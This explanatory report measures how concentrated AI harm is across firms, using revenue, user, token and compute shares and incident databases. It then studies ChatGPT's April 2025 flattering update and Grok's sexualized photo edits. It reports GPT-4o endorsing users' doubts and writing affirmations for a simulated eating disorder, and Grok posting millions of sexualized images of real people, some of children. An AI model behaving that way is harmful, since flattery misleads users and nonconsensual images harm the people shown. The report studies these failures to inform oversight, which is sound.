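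In May 2026, 34 AI start-ups had a combined revenue run rate of nearly $80 billion, according to a database kept by the technology news outlet The Information. Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of it, 4.5 percentage points more than six months earlier. That share implies an h of at least 0.63, but it covers only start-ups. As MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* points out, the sample leaves out public companies such as Google, which sells Gemini, and Microsoft, as well as firms that rent out AI servers.

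The research group Exponential View has tried to estimate the whole generative AI market without counting money twice. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* explains the method with the example of a customer who pays $100 to Cursor, a programming tool. Cursor pays about $60 of that to a developer such as Anthropic, which pays about $30 to a cloud company. The three companies' sales add up to $190, but Exponential View counts only the $100 the customer paid. Its founder, Azeem Azhar, told the economist Paul Krugman in *Talking With Azeem Azhar* (2026) that the market was running at $150 billion a year at the end of May. The group's estimate was $175 billion in June and was approaching $200 billion by late August.

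Anthropic's run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, and OpenAI's was above $40 billion in August, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*. Their combined $105 billion is 60% of the June total but only 53% of the August one. The corresponding values of h are

√((65/175)² + (40/175)²) ≈ 0.44 and √((65/200)² + (40/200)²) ≈ 0.38

The second estimate is probably more accurate, because its figures come from about the same time. Both are minimums, since they leave out Google, Microsoft and every other seller. The shares in these formulas also overlap, as in Gabaix's comparison of sales with GDP, because the $60 that Cursor pays the developer counts in both companies' sales.

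Developers keep much less of this money than their sales suggest. According to Exponential View figures that DeLong cites in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, customers spent $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Data-center operators ended up with $22.5 billion of that, developers with $5 billion and makers of applications with $2.5 billion. Sales are a better guide to harm than the amount developers keep, because a programmer who relies on bad code from Claude is harmed just as much if most of the fee went to Amazon for the servers.

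### Two ways to count the same sale

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are also hard to compare because the two companies count sales made through cloud companies differently. Suppose a bank pays $100 to use a model through a cloud company. If the model is Claude, Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. If Microsoft sells the bank an OpenAI model, OpenAI books only the part it receives, which for a long time was 20%, or $20. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) attributes the difference to which company is considered the "principal" in the sale, meaning the one that controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. Accounting rules allow either answer. Anthropic kept its method in the October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) note in *Anthropic,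 First Read*.

The effect on concentration is small. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to OpenAI's method would cut Anthropic's revenue by about 6% to 10%. That would reduce it from $65 billion to roughly $59–61 billion and lower h by 0.02 or 0.03.

Anthropic's method is arguably better for estimating harm, since a wrong answer from Claude does the same damage whether the customer bought access from Anthropic or from Amazon. Much of the use of OpenAI's models doesn't show up in its revenue. Epoch AI reports that since OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April 2026, it has received no share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts. According to MediaPost, Microsoft has also earned at least $6 billion from its Copilot products, which run partly on OpenAI models that it uses for free.

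Newer figures still put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in revenue. An amended version of Anthropic's filing reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $11.6 billion for the previous quarter and only $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is an annual rate of $68 billion, consistent with the $65 billion reported for July. OpenAI's annual rate was about $50 billion at the end of November. Forlini, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that it had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below the company's expectations.

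Together that makes about $118 billion, which is 59% of the August market total. The rest of the market has presumably grown since August, so the true share is probably lower.

Revenue also doesn't always track use. Price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million relative to the second quarter, as Nolan reports, while customers were using its models more. If harm is proportional to use, a firm that halves its prices and doubles its customers doubles its contribution to harm with no change in revenue.

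### Users

Counts of people give the lead back to OpenAI. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that at the end of May 2026 ChatGPT had 46% of the market for AI assistants, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, with every other assistant below 5%, as The American Bazaar reports. These shares give

h ≈ √(0.46² + 0.277² + 0.103²) ≈ 0.55

which is about what three equal firms would have.

Sensor Tower counted 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. The percentages match these counts divided by a total of about 2.4 billion, so a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is evidently counted twice. Double-counting affects hours spent less, and those are also concentrated, with the top three assistants accounting for 89% of the time people spend in assistant apps.

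OpenAI, which prefers to count weekly users, reported 900 million in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion at the start of December, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. About one user in twelve pays, so revenue is a poor measure of how many people use ChatGPT for everyday questions, such as those about a rash or a tax return.

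Surveys find somewhat less concentration. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 44% of American adults said they ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. Dividing each percentage by their sum to get shares gives an h of 0.48. These figures count someone who tried an assistant once the same as someone who uses it all day, which probably raises the shares of Copilot and Meta AI, because they are built into products that many people already have.

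The survey also counts brands rather than developers. If Copilot ran entirely on OpenAI's models, combining it with ChatGPT would raise h to 0.58. Copilot uses those models only in part, so the true value is between 0.48 and 0.58. A fault in one of OpenAI's models could therefore affect Copilot users who believe they have never used an OpenAI product.

Sensor Tower found that users are increasingly willing to switch assistants, often because of a particular event, and that many people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. People whose requests an assistant refuses can switch just as easily, so ChatGPT's 46% share is only an upper limit on how much deliberate misuse of assistants OpenAI could prevent by being stricter.

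### Tokens and open-weight models

Another measure of use is the number of tokens (pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one) that models read and write. Exponential View estimates that the world's models processed more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month in mid-2026, fourteen times as many as a year earlier.

Exponential View also calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. The index is the sum of firms' squared percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000, and h is the square root of the index divided by 10,000. The Business Engineer gives a score of 1,594 (h of about 0.40) for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products, measured by share of tokens. The index is higher at other levels of the industry: 2,589 for hosting (h of 0.51), 2,597 for applications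 (0.51) and 4,775 for chips (0.69), where Nvidia dominates. Developers therefore face more serious competition than Nvidia does.

Token shares are less concentrated than developers' revenue because open-weight models process a lot of text cheaply. OpenRouter is a marketplace where customers can send each request to any of several hundred models. Open-weight models accounted for about a third of its tokens by late 2025, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), and 69.1% by mid-2026, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026). The combined share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72% to 33% within a year.

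These numbers come from an unusual group of customers. People use OpenRouter to compare models and switch between them, so price matters a lot to them, whereas a company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic. Conversations in the ChatGPT app don't pass through OpenRouter either. OpenRouter is also small. Aubakirova and colleagues analyzed just over 100 trillion tokens, most of them from a period of about a year. The worldwide figures above imply that the world processed about 2.1 quadrillion tokens in a single month of mid-2025, about 20 times as many as in the whole study.

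*State of AI*, whose authors work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, nevertheless calls the marketplace a "representative lens" on how people use language models. That is hard to accept. Tunguz, an investor, more cautiously says that open models are still a fraction of overall use. Azhar offered anecdotal support for this, telling Krugman that when he visited about a dozen Chinese AI laboratories, everyone was using Claude for programming instead of the cheaper Chinese models.

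OpenRouter is more useful for comparing open-weight developers. Between November 2024 and November 2025, DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens there, Alibaba's Qwen models 5.6 trillion, Meta's Llama models 4.0 trillion and Mistral's models 2.9 trillion. DeepSeek had 43% of the top ten developers' total, and h among the ten was 0.49, almost as high as for assistants. By the end of the period, though, no model had more than about 25% of open-weight tokens, and MiniMax had gone from no use to substantial use in one quarter.

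Token counts from a marketplace also exclude open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Downloads of these models are a poor measure of their use. A company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, and an automated testing system may download the same files every night. If a few developers accounted for most downloads, that would show that their models are popular to try or build on, but not that they cause the most harm.

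### Do AI firms follow a power law?

It would be interesting to know whether the sizes of AI developers follow a power law, as those of American firms roughly do, but there are far too few developers to tell. The usual estimate of ζ, the exponent of the power law, takes the number of firms larger than the smallest one and divides it by the sum of the logarithms of their sizes relative to the smallest. For the five estimates of compute use,

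ζ ≈ 4 ÷ (ln(1.743/0.615) + ln(1.583/0.615) + ln(1.190/0.615) + ln(0.996/0.615)) ≈ 4 ÷ 3.13 ≈ 1.3

The standard error is about ζ/√4, or 0.64. The estimate is therefore consistent with an exponent of 1, which is Zipf's law, and with an exponent above 2, at which concentration would fall quickly as firms are added.

Even with a dozen developers, the standard error would be about 30% of the estimate. Matching the precision of Axtell's estimate for American firms would require nearly 400 developers. Distinguishing a power law from other skewed distributions is even harder.

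The answer would also depend on how size is measured. Assistant user counts of 1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million are fairly close to Zipf's ratios of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Compute is much more even, since Google DeepMind has 91% as much as OpenAI. Revenue drops far more steeply after the top two developers, Anthropic at $65 billion and OpenAI at $40 billion. Zipf's law would put the third at about $22 billion, but You and Bye found no other dedicated model developer with a run rate above $1 billion.

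None of this affects the formula, which uses only the actual shares. Even Gabaix calculated his 5.3% directly from companies' sales, not from a fitted power law. The same method works for AI even if the shares of smaller firms are unknown, because small shares add very little once squared. The assistants outside the top three together have 16% of users. If they were all tiny, h would be 0.547. If each had just under 5%, the most that Sensor Tower's figures allow, h would be 0.554.

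### Large within AI, small within the economy

The 0.55 for assistants and Gabaix's 5.3% have different denominators, so their ratio doesn't mean that AI is ten times as concentrated as the American economy. The AI figures are shares of the AI industry, while Gabaix divides each firm's sales by the output of the whole country.

To put OpenAI and Anthropic on Gabaix's scale, divide their August run rates by American GDP, which Azhar put at $32 trillion:

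√(65² + 40²) ÷ 32,000 ≈ 0.24%

That is less than a twentieth of Gabaix's value, and it is an overestimate because many of the two firms' customers are outside the United States. Hulten's theorem implies that if both firms became 10% less productive, American productivity would fall by about 0.03%. Each firm is therefore far less important economically to its country than Nokia was to Finland. This may change if the firms' revenue keeps growing several times faster than the economy.

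Firms' shares of AI compute, revenue and use are the right shares for judging who determines the harm from AI, because aggregate societal risk includes only harm from AI. They show how unevenly firms contribute to that harm, but not how large the harm is.

### Which measure fits which harm

The choice of measure makes a large difference. If each firm's harm varied independently by 30% a year, total harm would vary by about 16% when firms are weighted by their share of users, and by 5% when they are weighted by their share of compute use. The table lists each measure with the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same h (1/h²).

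| Measure | Date | Leading firms' share | h | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips owned | End of 2025 | Five hyperscalers, 71% | 0.34–0.38 | 7–9 |
| Compute used | End of 2025 | Five developers, 38% | 0.18 | 31 |
| Start-up revenue | May 2026 | Two developers, 89% | 0.63 or more | 2.5 or fewer |
| Generative AI revenue | August 2026 | Two developers, 53–60% | 0.38–0.44 | 5–7 |
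| Assistant users | May 2026 | Three assistants, 84% | 0.55 | 3.3 |
| Tokens | Mid-2026 | Not given | 0.40 | 6.3 |

The number of users or the time they spend is the natural measure for harms that happen in conversation, such as wrong medical answers and flattery. By either measure, OpenAI has by far the largest share, and Anthropic, which is first by revenue, is a distant third. These measures work less well for AI companions, which are apps that act as a friend or partner. Sensor Tower describes that market as still fragmented, so a dangerous companion app could come from a company that appears in none of these statistics.

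Revenue is a better measure of harms from businesses relying on AI, such as faulty software or bad financial analysis, because companies generally pay more to have AI do more of their work. Token counts also reflect this work, but they give much more weight to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The Business Engineer reports that an agent uses about 4.17 million tokens on a programming task, roughly 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. An agent that deletes a database can do more damage than a bad answer in a chat, but the average agent task is unlikely to do 1,200 times as much harm as the average conversation.

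Chip ownership matters for failures that start in data centers. If a fire or a cyberattack shuts down a large Amazon data center, customers of several developers may lose service at once. Amazon's share of the world's chips is a better measure of that risk than any developer's share of users.

Compute use is most relevant to the dangers of very capable models, including loss of control, because developers need large numbers of chips to train such models and to run many copies of them internally. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training. h is of little help in judging these dangers, since a single failure could be enough to cause the harm, but compute can show how many developers are able to build a dangerous model. Even a small share of compute may be enough to build one. SpaceXAI trained frontier models with under 4% of the world's compute, and Azhar found that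 Chinese developers had learned to build very capable models with far fewer chips than they wanted.

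## Which firms stand behind recorded AI incidents

Incident databases record the harm that reaches the news, which figures for compute, revenue and users do not. In the largest analysis of these records, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the incidents that researchers could match to companies' reports to the US securities regulator, but only about 16% of all recorded incidents.

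### Merging three databases

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether companies warn investors about the kinds of AI harm they later cause. To list incidents and the companies involved in each, they combined three public databases covering January 2016 to early September 2026. Human editors review submissions to two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which together supplied 2,872 incidents. The other 6,129 came from news reports collected automatically by a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

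Some incidents appear more than once in the OECD data. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that the monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news when a victim sues can become a second incident. Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model compare similar records and merge those about the same event. The model kept unclear cases separate, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. The total of 9,001 incidents therefore probably still includes some duplicates, most likely of events that stayed in the news for a long time.

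Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read every record and the articles it cited, and identified the organizations involved. On 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human's (Cohen's kappa was 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently labeled a tenth of the incidents. Over three runs, kappa between the two models was 0.86–0.92 for the organization that provided the AI system but only 0.66–0.84 for the one that used it. The agreement with the human is better evidence that the labels are accurate, because both models come from Anthropic and models from the same company tend to share errors.

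### Assigning responsibility

Allmendinger and colleagues took their definitions of "provider" and "deployer" from the EU's AI Act. A provider develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. A deployer is an organization that uses the system, so private individuals don't count. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google was the provider, and there was no deployer. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into giving them access to Instagram accounts. Meta was both the provider and the deployer.

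To calculate each company's share, the researchers assigned each incident to its deployers, or to its providers if they could find no deployer. If an incident had two deployers, they assigned half to each. If a bank's chatbot runs on another company's model and gives bad advice, the whole incident counts toward the bank's share. This understates the influence of developers, because the same fault in a developer's model may appear at many banks.

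The researchers separately counted companies that had supplied a component, such as the model inside another company's product. This added only 53 incidents. But news reports seldom describe the technology in much detail, and the count covered only companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It therefore left out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important suppliers of models. Anthropic did not file to go public until October 2026.

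### From 76% to 16%

Of the 9,001 incidents, 2,230 involve at least one company that files with the SEC. The researchers needed filings from before and after each incident, which left 1,901. The five companies' share of all incidents is therefore at least

0.76 × 1,901 ÷ 9,001 ≈ 1,445 ÷ 9,001 ≈ 16%

This is a minimum because the five may also have been involved in some of the 329 incidents that lacked filings. If they were responsible for all of those, their share would be 20%. Counting incidents they shared with other companies in full could raise it further, but not above 25% without new information about who was involved, because only 2,230 incidents involve any SEC filer.

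OpenAI is missing from the 76% because it is a private company, although it appears in more incidents than any SEC filer except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X come next among the private companies. Allmendinger and colleagues don't give counts for these private companies, but OpenAI must have more than Amazon's 150 matched incidents. A top five that included private companies would therefore have a somewhat larger share than 16%.

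The remaining 6,771 incidents, or 75%, involve no SEC filer. Some involve private companies, individuals, or public bodies such as police forces. Others have no named party in the records.

### Cars, warehouses and search results

Only two of the five companies, Alphabet and Meta, are also among the five American developers with the most compute. Tesla is on the list largely because of crashes involving its driver-assistance software. In one of Amazon's incidents, in December 2018, a warehouse robot in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to the hospital. Better testing of frontier models would not have prevented either kind of accident.

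Even Alphabet's and Meta's incidents often have little to do with frontier models. In one of Alphabet's, a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Meta's include scam advertisements on Facebook that used deepfake videos made by the scammers, not by Meta.

The mix may be shifting toward chatbots. Among system failures (errors, malfunctions and attacks on AI systems) of a type that the company had disclosed in its filings, all 36 from 2016 to 2019 involved Tesla. Between 2024 and 2026, Alphabet was involved in 165 of 307 and Tesla in 56. Part of this change reflects new warnings in Alphabet's filings, so the figures overstate how much the incidents themselves changed.

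### Misuse, often with no company named

People deliberately misusing AI caused 3,828 of the incidents, or 43%. Of these, 1,706 have neither a provider nor a deployer on record. Misuse accounts for only about 150 of the matched incidents, or 8%, and those 150 are 4% of all recorded misuse. The 76% figure is therefore very weak evidence about scams and deepfakes.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 generative AI incidents from the two edited databases. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, and false statements by a model contributed to 56. Most incidents harmed people who hadn't used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake.

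The tools that Li and colleagues could identify as the source of fake nude images were all built on open-source models such as Stable Diffusion. An incident database may list the person who made the image as responsible, or list nobody, but the developer that released the underlying model made every tool based on it easier to build. The release mattered less if the toolmakers could have used another open model.

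If all 1,706 misuse incidents with no named organization had involved the five companies' tools, those companies' share of all incidents would rise from 16% to 35%. The true figure is probably much closer to 16%, since many deepfake tools come from elsewhere, but the records are too incomplete to confirm this.

### Earlier counts

Smaller studies also find that the biggest companies are responsible for a minority of incidents. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents, and Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, counted how often each deployer appeared. Tesla had 39 incidents, Facebook 36, Google 28, Amazon 21, OpenAI 20 and the robotaxi company Cruise 12. These counts give

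h ≈ √(39² + 36² + 28² + 21² + 20² + 12²) ÷ 657 ≈ 0.10

Even if all the other named deployers had 12 incidents each, h would be only 0.15. By this measure, recorded harm is far less concentrated than the use of AI assistants, where h is 0.55, and slightly less concentrated than compute use, where h is 0.18.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found a larger share in the same database a year later. It counted an incident if any of 16 big technology companies, including OpenAI, TikTok's owner ByteDance and several Chinese firms, had developed or deployed the AI system.

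| Study | Incidents | Companies counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Nene | 657, to May 2024 | Top five named deployers | 22% |
| Richards and colleagues | 962, to March 2025 | 16 big technology companies | 35% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, matched to SEC filings | 1,901, to September 2026 | Top five SEC filers | 76% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, all incidents | 9,001, to September 2026 | The same five | At least 16% |

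The 76% is the outlier because its calculation excludes most of the incidents that involved no large listed company. The other shares differ because they were calculated for different companies, with different rules for assigning incidents, and from different databases.

Richards and colleagues also asked whether companies answer for the harm once they are identified. Of the 48 incidents with a recorded response, 29% had no known developer or deployer, compared with only 9.4% of all incidents. Most of these unattributed cases were deepfakes. For example, parents, police and lawmakers all reacted when AI-generated nude images of students reportedly circulated at a New Jersey high school. By contrast, incidents in which one organization was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the total but only 33% of those with a response.

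Almost all the recorded responses came from victims and other outsiders, or were comments that companies gave when asked. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer volunteered. The comparison is tentative because it covers only 48 incidents, but it suggests that a company can appear in the databases often without having to do much about it. Some companies did act, such as Cruise, which recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

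### Why incident counts are a poor measure of risk

The founders of the AI Incident Database wanted to help engineers avoid repeating mistakes. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) describes the database as an answer to the question of what can go wrong when someone deploys a system. One clear example of a failure is nearly as useful for that purpose as a thousand, but the number of cases matters a great deal when estimating each firm's share of the harm.

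An incident enters a database only if someone notices the harm, recognizes that AI was involved and reports it. Journalists are more likely to write about a famous company, and volunteers are more likely to submit what they read in English. Agarwal and Nene found that four people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that *The Guardian* was the most common source. In the AIAAIC Repository, 47% of incidents were in the United States and 6% in China. Chinese developers therefore probably account for a larger share of the harm than of the recorded incidents.

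A company can also look worse because it searches for misuse and discloses what it finds. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's own disclosures as one measure of incidents, but warns that companies that invest more in detecting violations find more of them.

Counts also ignore severity. A fatal Tesla crash counts as one incident, and so does a Stanford study showing that five companies' speech recognition made more errors for Black speakers. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* scores the severity of incidents in ten categories of harm, which could help researchers weight them. But the scores are limited by the quality of the underlying reports, and Agarwal and Nene found severity difficult to judge from the information in the databases.

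Mengesha and colleagues show that incident counts can greatly understate actual harm. They looked for conversations in which an AI assistant encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Most of the twelve described single cases or safety tests, but two summarized widespread problems, so the twelve together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

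The researchers then separately estimated, mainly from OpenAI's published data, that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought help with these problems rose from about 4 million to 12 million. So the number of entries grew sixfold and the number of harmful conversations grew by about 70%, while the proportion of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%. These figures are rough because the researchers assumed that other companies' assistants behave like ChatGPT. Still, anyone relying on the number of entries would have badly misjudged both the size of the problem and its growth.

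Some harms are never recorded as incidents because they build up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives emotional dependence on AI as an example. If companion apps cause much of this harm, their makers' share of recorded incidents will understate their share of actual harm.

Catastrophes, by contrast, are missing because none on the feared scale has happened yet. If five firms had each had a 1% chance a year of causing one over the roughly ten years the databases cover, the chance of no catastrophe would still be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. An empty record is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low, and it can't show which firm is the most dangerous.

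Near misses would be more informative, but the public may not hear about them. California requires large frontier developers to report loss-of-control events, security breaches and catastrophic harms to the authorities, and New York will from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither law requires the reports to be public.

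## Two product decisions: ChatGPT's flattering update and Grok's image editing

We can learn little from incident counts about how much one company's decision changed the total harm. We can learn more from single events with known dates, which Gabaix suggested studying. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Around the start of 2026, xAI (also called SpaceXAI, and renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence in October 2026) let people on the social network X edit strangers' photos with its chatbot Grok, which then posted millions of sexualized images.

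### How the flattering update got through

The update changed GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had used in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

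The updated model endorsed users' doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests, including automated tests of its skills and behavior and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm that malicious users might do, whereas flattery harms people who ask in good faith. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process had no test for it.

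The only warning came from expert testers who try out each model by hand. Some said the model felt slightly off, although nobody explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI went with the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the update for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 10,000 of them got a reply that made a real problem worse, that would be 50,000 people. OpenAI's accounts don't estimate how many replies were harmful.

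OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to give more weight to its hands-on testers. It said it would block a launch over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even if users in trials liked the model, and would release some updates to volunteers first. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates from then on.

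### OpenAI's mistake and a common tendency

The new reward signal, the missing test and the decision to overrule the testers were all specific to OpenAI. To find out how much of the harm was also specific to OpenAI, we would ideally compare ChatGPT with its rivals in the same week, as the granular residual compares a firm's growth with its peers'. OpenAI's accounts of the update have no data on rivals' models, so the next best option is to compare GPT-4o with its previous version. Competition and the industry's training methods can hardly have changed between Wednesday and Friday of one week, yet ChatGPT became much more flattering, and the problem receded when OpenAI restored the old version. The immediate cause was therefore almost certainly inside OpenAI.

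Any developer that trains models on human ratings can run into sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a pattern in which models give answers that win human approval, sometimes by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate them. Restoring the old version of GPT-4o removed the flattery added in late April, but not any that was there before.

How quickly a large developer notices its mistakes can matter more than how bad they are, as a rough calculation for the flattering update shows. Suppose ChatGPT caused 46% of the harm from flattery, in line with its share of assistant users a year later, and the update increased its contribution by half while rivals' contributions stayed the same. Total harm would have been 23% higher while the update lasted. Because OpenAI withdrew the update after five days, the increase in the year's total would have been only 0.3%. If OpenAI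 had missed the problem for a year, the increase would have been the full 23%.

### Grok's image editor

On 29 December 2025, X began offering a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo with a request, and Grok would post the edited picture publicly in the same thread. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that several accounts made such requests under a photo of her in a hijab, and that Grok posted versions without the hijab and in lingerie. She sued in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), and no court has yet ruled on her claims.

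Use of the feature surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

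There are two main estimates of how many of these images were sexual. The *Times* journalists used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualized images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classified 65% as sexualized. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that applying this share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period gives about 3 million sexualized images.

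The estimates differ mainly because the CCDH also counted men and children. Its estimate of 3 million images includes almost 2 million of women, close to the *Times* figure. The CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, which implies about 23,000 in total. With so few cases in the sample, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Neither figure is a count of victims or nonconsensual images. The CCDH included pictures of people in swimwear and did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether the subjects had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. Some users may have edited photos of themselves, though many clearly did not. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin analyzed about 500 posts prompting Grok, and The Guardian reported that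 nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors.

### Restrictions, investigations and lawsuits

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later X said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely refused to make images of people in bikinis but still made images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. In February Reuters found that Grok still made sexualized images even when users warned it that the subjects had not consented, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026).

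Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and several other governments opened investigations. The British regulator Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). French police were already investigating X over other matters, including its algorithms, and in May the Paris prosecutor asked judges to place Musk and his companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

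The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was still open in early December 2026. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that X has published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as low risk.

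On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over the images. Both sued under consumer protection laws, accusing the companies of misleading people about Grok's safety. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per willful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Individuals have filed more than a dozen other lawsuits.

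xAI blames its users, saying they deliberately broke its rules and worked around its safeguards. It has sued at least two of them, starting with a South Carolina man in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). In Britain, it is defending itself against Jess Asato, a member of parliament whose photos Grok users sexualized, by arguing that an obviously fictitious image cannot violate anyone's privacy.

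### What was different about Grok

Users asked for the images, but there is little reason to think that many more people wanted them in January than in early December. In between, X had put an editor next to everyone's photos, and its owner had advertised it. Other decisions at the company also made abuse more likely. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot was growing toward an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

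Neither the *Times* nor the CCDH counted images from ChatGPT or Gemini, so their figures can't show how much sexualized material those assistants produced in the same weeks. However, experts on online harassment told the *Times* that similar tools existed elsewhere but that the scale and public nature of the images on X were unique. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted about 42 times that many sexualized images of women in nine days, although most of the forum's videos were presumably more explicit than a picture of someone in a bikini.

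The comparison also suggests that many of Grok's users would not have gone elsewhere if it had refused. Much of what attracted abusers was that Grok posted its pictures publicly under the victim's own photo, which a separate app does not do.

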